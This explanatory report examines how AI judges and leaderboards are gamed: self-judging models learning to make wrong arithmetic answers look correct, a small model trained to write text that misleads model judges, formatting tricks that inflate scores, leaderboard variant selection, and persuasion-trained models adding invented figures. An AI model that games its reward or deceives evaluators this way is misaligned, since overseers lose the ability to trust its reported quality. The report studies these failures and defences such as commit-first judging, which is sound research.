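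Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question in each. The estimator was updated after every round and the prover after every fifth, so the prover had at most 20 updates. The prover trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The estimator learned from the stronger models' verdicts rather than as the prover's zero-sum opponent. It was trained to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the result. An estimate of 0.8 for a true claim scores 0.04, while an estimator that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25.

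Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and its Brier score improved slightly early on, then kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs stayed close to the original model's. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters also produced unstable estimates and rewards near zero. The largest run took four days to complete 120 rounds.

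In a published debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the prover's parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it could see the passage. Under the rules of the theoretical game, a prover that knew which parts were true could exploit these estimates to gain about 0.5 at the final check. The prover's low rewards suggest it did not find this strategy, so neither player was close to a best response.

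Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the players settled on degenerate strategies that either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. But their results show uninformative play and no learned exploit, and they say in their discussion that the reward did not teach the prover to exploit the estimator's errors. The experiment is therefore not evidence that training found a way to cheat in this game.

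Guan and Hou conclude that a game can have a good equilibrium that ordinary training doesn't reach, and they describe the failure as structural rather than a result of using small models. Their theoretical example, in which a proposer keeps winning with a wrong answer, makes this plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The prover did not produce coherent splits, the estimator could barely tell true parts from false ones, and the stronger models' verdicts were noisy, so the conditions for the guarantees were missing from the start. Guan and Hou also kept the trees shallow and did not test obfuscated arguments. They describe two comparison methods, direct answering and ordinary debate, but report no results for either, so it is unclear whether these models could have learned the reading task under any rules.

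Guan and Hou propose training in stages to tell these explanations apart. Researchers would begin with parts that a program can check exactly and train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. They would then freeze it while the prover learns, and train both together only if that works. If a capable prover still failed to learn against an accurate estimator and a reliable check, the rules of the game or the training method would be a much more likely cause than model size.

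## Models trained on their own verdicts

When DeepMind's player trained without a critic, its reward rose while its accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. That judge was a separate, weaker model. A model can also act as its own judge, which lets developers train it on questions without an answer key. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, introduced a version of this method and reported that the model improved over several rounds at following instructions and at judging.

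In a simple version, the model writes several answers to a question. It then rereads the question with each answer separately and accepts or rejects that answer without seeing a reference answer. The training algorithm pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one and shifts the model towards the first and away from the second. If the model accepts all its answers or rejects them all, there is no pair to learn from. The model's own answers compete with each other and the model is the referee, but a wrong answer that wins is still a case of referee manipulation.

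Self-judging is most likely to work on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used Countdown puzzles, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 7 × 3 − 2 = 19. They trained the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B with an unchanging copy of itself as judge. They tried four sets of judging instructions. With the most explicit set, the model improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked the arithmetic. With the other three, it learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers.

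The researchers found the reliable instructions by trial and error, and they could tell which ones worked because a program could check every answer. Trainers who use self-judging because they have no such program can't choose their instructions this way.

### Rising approval and flat accuracy

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) follows up an experiment in which self-judging failed. The experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and mainly tested the small open model Qwen3-4B. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, scored them and trained on the resulting pairs. The researcher then checked its answers to 1,319 other questions against an answer key that the judge never saw. The share of answers that the judge approved rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at 0.20.

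Accuracy was this low because the researcher suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning and made it return a short structured answer. When the same model could reason, it solved 93% of the problems. At that accuracy, approval could have exceeded accuracy by at most 7 percentage points.

The gaps were also smaller in tests with normal reasoning on harder tasks. Before any training, approval exceeded accuracy by 52 points on the arithmetic problems, compared with about 28 points for a smaller Qwen model on programming problems. For another model on competition mathematics, counting only complete answers, the gap was 14 or 29 points, depending on how strict the judging instructions were.

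Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing. The original judge, which had not been through the training, accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterward, although the number of wrong answers hardly changed. With larger Qwen models, the rate rose from 44% to 93% and from 60% to 89%. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

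When the researcher rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the judge did not become more lenient towards the model's answers, so rewarding approval had caused the leniency. But accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points in that run, so two rounds could teach the model little arithmetic under these conditions. The flat accuracy under self-judging is therefore weaker evidence against the method than the rise in false approvals.

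The failure also did not occur in every run. In three of five runs with Google's Gemma-3-12B, approval rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, but it did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24% throughout.

### How far approval can exceed accuracy

A judge's approval rate has two parts: the correct answers it accepts and the wrong answers it accepts. Subtracting the accuracy gives the amount by which approval overstates the truth:

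- approval = accuracy × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate
- approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate − accuracy × false rejection rate

On the programming problems, the model's accuracy was 0.301. It accepted 44.5% of its wrong programs and rejected about 11.9% of its correct ones:

approval − accuracy = 0.699 × 0.445 − 0.301 × 0.119 = 0.311 − 0.036 = 0.275

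The false acceptance rate can't exceed 1 and the false rejection rate can't fall below 0, so the difference is never larger than 1 − accuracy. In the arithmetic experiment, accuracy was 0.20, so the limit was 0.80. Training brought the difference to 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74, which means the judge must have accepted at least 0.74 / 0.80, or 92.5%, of the wrong answers.

The limit shows that self-judging is most dangerous on problems the model usually gets wrong, which are also the problems on which it has the most to learn. But a small difference between approval and accuracy doesn't prove that a judge is sound, because wrongly approved answers can offset wrongly rejected ones. If half the answers are correct and the judge misjudges 30% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, it approves 50% of all answers, which exactly matches the model's accuracy.

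Gupta and Joshi predict learning from a different measure, the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. After training, that gap was only about 0.06 for the arithmetic judge, so the model had almost no incentive to produce correct answers.

### Why adding judges did not help

Many of the answers that satisfied the player's own judge also satisfied other judges. The researcher showed the player's answers from before and after training to judges that had played no part in it. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. A larger Qwen model accepted 77%. These results suggest that using a judge from another developer, which should have different weaknesses, is not a complete safeguard.

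A panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all approved accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The strictest judge alone would have accepted 57%. If the three had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted 47%. The panel therefore failed mostly because each judge was easy to fool with these answers. The judges' tendency to be fooled by the same answers added only 8 percentage points.

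Using such a panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. A larger Qwen model outside the panel also accepted more of the wrong answers, rising from 56% to 85%.

In general, combining judges can't remove a bias they share. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, whether or not it is correct. If three such judges independently accept an answer 50% of the time, all three accept it 12.5% of the time. If the player makes the answer plausible enough that each accepts it 95% of the time, all three accept it 86% of the time. The same reasoning applies to majority votes and any other rule under which an extra vote in favour never turns an acceptance into a rejection. A panel makes the player write more plausible answers but doesn't reward it for correct ones. This no longer holds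 if one judge has a veto and its verdict depends on whether the answer is correct.

Judges also share mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, here 0.391, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

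equivalent judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Choosing better models does not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. The models picked the better of two responses 92% of the time on average, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Five weaker models, each judging under two sets of instructions, gave ten votes worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

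However, this measure doesn't rank panels by quality. Hossain and colleagues also combined frontier and weaker models in a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

A shared bias can also do lasting damage without any manipulation. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained Llama model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions outside its training set. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the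 same 12 answers, and the two models trained on its verdicts refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

### Making the judge answer first

A judge that reads an answer before forming its own view tends to follow it. In the arithmetic experiment, the researcher told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the player's answer if unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. The researcher then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the player's, and accepted the player's answer only if the two matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the player's answer throughout.

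Gozel calls this commit-first judging. To see why it works, suppose that the judge solves the problem without being influenced by the player's answer. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it must have got the problem wrong too:

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy = 1 − 0.93 = 0.07

The measured rate was lower still because two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem rarely match. Under the earlier instructions the rate was 0.719, about ten times the limit, which shows that the judge had not been working independently.

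The researcher also trained the player on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the player's answer. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The player's accuracy stayed roughly the same, so the change prevented the manipulation without making the player better at arithmetic.

The experiment was unusually well suited to this fix because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the player, which had to answer without reasoning, solved about 20%. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved the problems itself also had up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra reasoning.

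Having a judge solve the problem before judging doesn't help if the judge can't solve it. The researcher had judges choose the best of 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems. When an 8-billion-parameter model had to commit to its own solution first, the difference between approval and accuracy fell from 0.378 to 0.227. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the difference rose from 0.588 to 0.637. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion and warned that a judge confident in its own wrong answer may reject correct ones. The method also needs answers that can be compared, so it works better for calculations than for essays.

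Gozel tested commit-first judging on four small programming tasks. One model wrote 96 solutions to each task in rounds of eight, and the two with the best scores guided the next round. Half of each score came from tests that the search could see and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests showed which solutions were correct. On two of the tasks, the model wrote correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to exploit. For the other two tasks, the table shows how many of the 96 solutions scored highly but failed the hidden tests, with two runs for each method.

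| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the accepted programs merged intervals that did not touch, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. The ordinary judge cited the line responsible as a reason for a perfect score. In the second task, the commit-first judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, and the search favoured programs that did the same. One run ended with programs that passed the same number of hidden tests as the judge's solution.

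Gozel recommends asking a judge to solve the tasks first, which cost only pennies here. The judge failed the second task in all three attempts, which explains the result on that task. The check was less clear for the first task, which the judge solved once in three attempts. The judge's recorded solution happened to be correct, so the perfect result may have been partly luck. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the first task every time, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it when it served as an ordinary judge.

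Gozel also examined the standard judge settings in eight popular evaluation toolkits. None of the 24 relevant settings used commit-first judging. Nine included an instruction for the judge to work through the problem with the player's answer already in view, the approach that had failed in the arithmetic experiment. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges, but the settings are public, so anyone can check them.

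A judge that has the right answer can still be fooled if it is free to weigh other things. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident during 16 training runs in which GPT-4o compared a model's answers with reference answers. In one run, judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside the training data, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The model had started adding headings, bullet points and sections called "Key context". In a check on 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

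Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' answers without changing their content, and this alone raised their scores by 7 to 13 percentage points. The model in this run had therefore learned to exploit presentation, whereas the arithmetic player had learned to make errors that looked right. Su replaced the long grading instructions with a short question asking whether the two answers meant the same thing, and saw no such jump in later runs.

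### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can also supply its own reward without judging anything. It answers each question many times, and the training rewards the most common answer. Yue and Vance rewarded their models for agreeing with the majority of their answers from before training, and for saying "I don't know" when those answers disagreed. On new questions, the models did almost as well as those trained with an answer key, with an average difference of 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. They still answered about nine in ten of the former-state capitals they had known.

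This works even though a model's most common answer is often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each adjustment to the model combines lessons from a whole batch of questions, and a question's own lesson accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Unrelated mistakes largely cancel out, as random refereeing errors do, while correct lessons tend to push the model in the same direction.

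When the researchers reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, the combined adjustment kept its direction. It did not when they reversed the same share by a common rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. A judge that too readily accepts plausible answers makes this second kind of mistake, because the same weakness affects its verdicts on many questions.

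Majority rewards can still fail in longer training, when the model keeps updating the vote it learns from. In one run that Gupta and Joshi report, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. As the model becomes more consistent, it agrees with itself more often even where it is wrong. Limited outside checking can prevent this. In another study in their survey, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems stopped the collapse when the trainers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

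## Chatbots competing for votes

Contests between chatbots have mostly relied on human opinion, because conversations don't have correct answers to check, as arithmetic and programming problems do.

### The Loebner Prize

In 1990, the American inventor Hugh Loebner launched an annual prize for the program that judges found most human-like. The contest was based on the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Usually, a judge exchanged typed messages with a program and a person and tried to tell which was which. Loebner pledged a gold medal and $100,000 for the first program that could pass as human. Each year, a smaller prize went to the best entrant, even if it was unconvincing.

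In the first contest, in 1991, each program had to discuss only one topic, which its author chose. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation". The computer scientist Stuart Shieber objected that whimsy is a style, not a topic, so choosing it excused nonsensical replies. The program also imitated human typing errors. Other entrants answered questions with questions or changed the subject. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that came second in 2005 and 2008, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges an innocent explanation for its bad grammar and gaps in knowledge. At a separate contest in 2014, 33% of the judges took it for a human.

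A contest of this kind openly rewards fooling the judge, since a judge who takes a program for a person is wrong. It measures intelligence only if fooling the judge requires intelligence, but typing errors can help a program pass as a person, and making them takes no intelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called the prize a publicity stunt that did nothing for the field.

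### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two competing, unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every player a positive strength:

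chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If B also wins 60 of 100 votes against C, A is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as C and should win 2.25 / 3.25 = 69% of votes against it, even if no one has compared the two directly.

Arena publishes the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength:

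chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 18 | 52.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |

The leading models have very similar scores. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the rankings for the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505, and Kimi K3 was twelfth with 1489. With an 18-point gap, the leader should win only 52.6% of votes against Kimi K3. In a nearly even contest, one extra vote in every hundred adds about seven points. A writing style that won three more votes in every hundred could lift a model from twelfth to first without making its answers more accurate.

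Whether such a win counts as referee manipulation depends on what the votes are supposed to measure. IT之家 notes that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences rather than a test of ability. A model that pleases voters with its style deserves its rank if the ranking is meant to measure preference, but the same win is misleading if a company uses the ranking to find the most accurate model.

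### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of it, which ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, treats this score as a marketing claim, separate from the model's documented test results. Users soon noticed that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The released model ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, although the gaps between neighbouring models were often small.

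Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But Meta did not say that the result did not apply to the model people could download. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contested votes, added the released model to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its policy.

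The 30 April 2026 version of that policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, covers models that get a public score on Arena before their full release. The developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

This rule addresses the substitution, which was the clearest problem in the Llama case. The voters had fairly reported which answers they preferred, and the mistake was applying their votes to a different model. The rule doesn't stop a company from tuning a model to please voters and then releasing that same model.

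### Private testing of many variants

Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants on the main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4 came out, or 43 counting those on the leaderboard for image questions. Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. A developer could see how all its variants had scored and publish only the best result.

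To see how much this could help, Cohere entered two identical copies of one of its models without telling LMArena they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Cohere also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Testing also gives developers the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received less than a third between them. Past questions help with future ones, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from nothing to 70%, its win rate against a fixed rival on Arena-Hard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.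 Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January. It also objected that the training experiment did not show what would happen with human voters, because a model judges the answers in Arena-Hard.

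The organisers also denied that their policy was unstated, because they had published their rules on unreleased models in March 2024. Those rules, from LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, allowed anonymous testing, private results and withdrawal by the developer. But the organisers promised to state explicitly in future that developers could test several variants, so the critics had a point about that part of the policy.

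LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores were consistent because their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can choose which of two consistent scores to publish will choose the higher one.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

A model's score is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors vote and what they ask. The typical size of this luck, called the standard error, is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes in fairly even contests. With 3,000 votes, it is about 6.3 points. If a developer enters several identical models and publishes the highest score, that score will usually be a lucky one. The table shows the average effect, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

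| Identical models entered | Highest score, in standard errors above the true score | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

LMArena's own simulation gave a similar result, about 11 points for 50 models with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary box in their paper still gives about 100 points from ten. Voters liked some of their variants more than others, so the best score reflected real preference as well as luck.

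*Feedback on Figure 7*, a note on LMArena's statistical objections, argues that the critics should not have combined these effects, because luck disappears as new votes come in and helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The argument about luck is sound if the published score uses only new votes. If the old votes still count, half the excess from luck remains after the number of votes has doubled.

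The other argument depends on voters preferring a variant because it is better. Suppose 27 variants are equally accurate, but differences in tone and length give their true scores a standard deviation of 20 points. The most popular will be about 40 points above the average and will win 56% of votes against an average variant. New votes won't remove this lead, because new voters share the old voters' tastes. Like training on a simulated audience, choosing the winner therefore favours whatever pleases voters, even if nobody intended to exploit their tastes.

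### What style control corrects

In August 2024, the organisers began to estimate how much of a model's score came from the appearance of its answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which they call style control. It adds four measures to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and passages in bold type. For each pair of answers, the length measure starts from:

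length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The calculation then uses all the votes to jointly estimate how much each style feature helps and how strong each model is.

Suppose a model wins 55% of votes against a rival, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. Its answers are also longer. Based on all the votes, that extra length alone would probably give a model 53% of votes against an otherwise equal rival, or a lead of 21 points. Style control subtracts those 21 points, leaving a lead of 14, which corresponds to 52% of votes.

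After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, dropped below most of the leading models in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than formatting.

After the Llama 4 episode, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to the features that the ranking corrects for. Meta's experimental model and Grok-3 both fell in the corrected ranking. Very positive answers had won 64% of votes against neutral ones. But when the calculation included all the features together, length had a weight of 0.238, while the next largest in size was −0.043, for a negative tone. The weight for emojis was −0.004, which suggests that they won few votes by themselves, although they attracted the most attention in the Llama case.

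Style control relies on past votes, not on an experiment that varies style while keeping the content fixed. If a longer answer wins because it explains its reasoning, the correction takes away credit the model deserves. It also can't correct for anything it doesn't measure, such as flattery or confident false statements. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers containing factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Measuring length would correct part of that bias, but counting words or headings can't detect factual errors.

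### Arena in late 2026

Arena sells detailed evaluations to the developers it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these sales had reached $100 million a year by June. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena needs a reputation for fairness to sell its evaluations, but it depends for revenue on the companies that most want a high rank.

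Arena's policy still lets developers test several variants in private, with no published limit on the number. If a developer releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which should remove most of the luck from the score. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the scores of all variants and to limit how many a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has done neither, but it now publishes a list of retired models, which they had also requested.

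*Arena incentives degrade ecological validity*, a commentary by the investment research firm Sacra, argues that developers have a growing incentive to tune models for Arena votes, even if this makes the models worse for ordinary use. The argument is plausible, but the commentary does not measure how much developers do so.

Arena continues to find biases in the votes. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into contests between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena corrected for both biases the same way as for style.

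Arena has also begun to rank AI agents by what happens while they work, not only by votes. These measures can have loopholes too. Until 30 September, one of them checked only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to score and an agent that made none earned nothing. Arena now assesses every turn it can judge, and it doesn't report that any developer exploited the old rule.

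In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. A false claim to have finished could easily win the vote of a user who doesn't check the work.

### A small model that fooled the machine judges

Human votes take time to collect, so developers often use Arena-Hard instead, in which a model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed rival model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can score highly on this test without giving good answers.

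The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the best available judge and used its ratings to train smaller judges. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained small chat models to earn high scores from the smaller judges and had the large judge rate the results.

With judges that scored immediately, the chat models soon earned nearly the maximum reward, but the large judge's ratings eventually fell. Using a bigger judge only delayed the decline. With judges that reasoned first, the large judge's ratings rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. The researchers might have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem if they had not read the answers.

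The researchers examined more than 100 answers from the most successful model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to write text that misled the judge into giving a high score instead of doing what users had asked. The text still worked on the large judge after they rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against the tactic.

It also worked on Arena-Hard, where the judge was GPT-4.1, a model from outside the experiment. The small model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on a set of hard questions. Another version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard questions, close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4% and 86.8%).

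Models based on Qwen did not reach the same level, and training did not raise the large judge's ratings in the same way when the smaller judges had not learned from its written reasoning. Perhaps this reasoning passed the large judge's weaknesses on to the smaller judges, and the chat model then learned to exploit them. But the success against GPT-4.1 shows that the weaknesses were not confined to one family of judges.

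Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between rankings on an earlier version of Arena-Hard and rankings from human votes. That figure comes from models that mostly tried to answer the questions, so it is weak evidence that the two rankings would agree on a model trained to mislead the judge. The researchers did not test their model with Arena's voters, but someone who asked for a story and didn't get one would probably have voted for the other answer.

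## Models trained to win customers, voters and readers

A company that wants more persuasive advertisements might train its model on simulated customers, just as developers use model judges in place of Arena's voters. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain*, training models to sell products, win elections and attract likes on social media. The trained models won more often, but their messages usually contained more of the problems the researchers checked for, such as invented figures.

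### Two messages about the same product

The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small and open. In each round, a model received a product description from Amazon, the biography of a candidate for the US Congress or a news article. It then wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign speech or post, with instructions to make them appealing but faithful to the source.

The judges were twenty simulated people, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, all played by GPT-4o-mini from short character sketches. Each judge read both messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one message.

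El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it. Text feedback added a second task, predicting what each audience member would think of the two messages. Each contest used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the tests, the trained model competed against its untrained version.

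The simulated customers were told to choose between two products, but both pitches described the same one, so neither had the advantage of a better product. A pitch could win through clear writing and well-chosen facts, a style the audience liked, or made-up selling points.

### More wins and more flagged messages

After training with text feedback, Llama beat its untrained version in 55.9% of comparisons in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. Qwen, trained the same way, won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. Rejection fine-tuning produced slightly smaller gains on average.

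The researchers then had GPT-4o check the messages for five problems. The table shows the share of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Contest | Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
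| Social media | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The abstract gives the results as relative increases. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% increase in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. A 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour.

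The social media figures are the only set that all come from one training run. In sales, Llama's 6.3-point gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from training with text feedback. In elections, Llama gained the votes, but the increases in disinformation and populism were Qwen's.

### How the researchers measured deception

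The disinformation check flagged messages containing figures that were missing from their source. It caught a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78. But it would flag a correct figure that the model drew from elsewhere, and it would miss a false claim without a number. The populism check flagged phrases such as "take back", which need not be false.

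The misrepresentation check tested whether a pitch recommended or excused unfair or deceptive business practices, which is an odd way to look for false product claims. In the main published example, a pitch said a watch case was silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The claim was unsupported but may well have been true.

People labelled 20 examples for each check, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 18 examples for four of the checks and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. That is reasonable agreement, but only ten of the 20 examples were clean, which is too few to measure the false alarm rate when the problem affects only one or two messages in a hundred.

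The evidence for the sales result is particularly weak. In three checks, GPT-4o flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained Llama's 1,024 pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 after training with text feedback, so the whole 14% increase comes from the first check. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more reliable, with similar counts in all three checks.

The flagged messages also account for only a small part of the extra wins. A message can raise its share of votes from 50% to 100% at most, so the 2.6% of Llama's pitches with flagged misrepresentation could have added no more than 0.026 × 50 = 1.3 percentage points to its 5.9-point gain. For Qwen's posts with invented figures, the limit is 2.4 points out of 7.5. The rest of the gain may have come from a style that GPT-4o-mini favours or from false claims that the checks missed.

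### What a simulated audience cannot show

The results depended partly on who was in the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language again increased. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%.

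The researchers also showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the test indicates. The result still suggests that the gain in appeal carries over to people. It doesn't show that people fell for false claims, because the researchers did not compare people's choices on accurate and inaccurate pitches.

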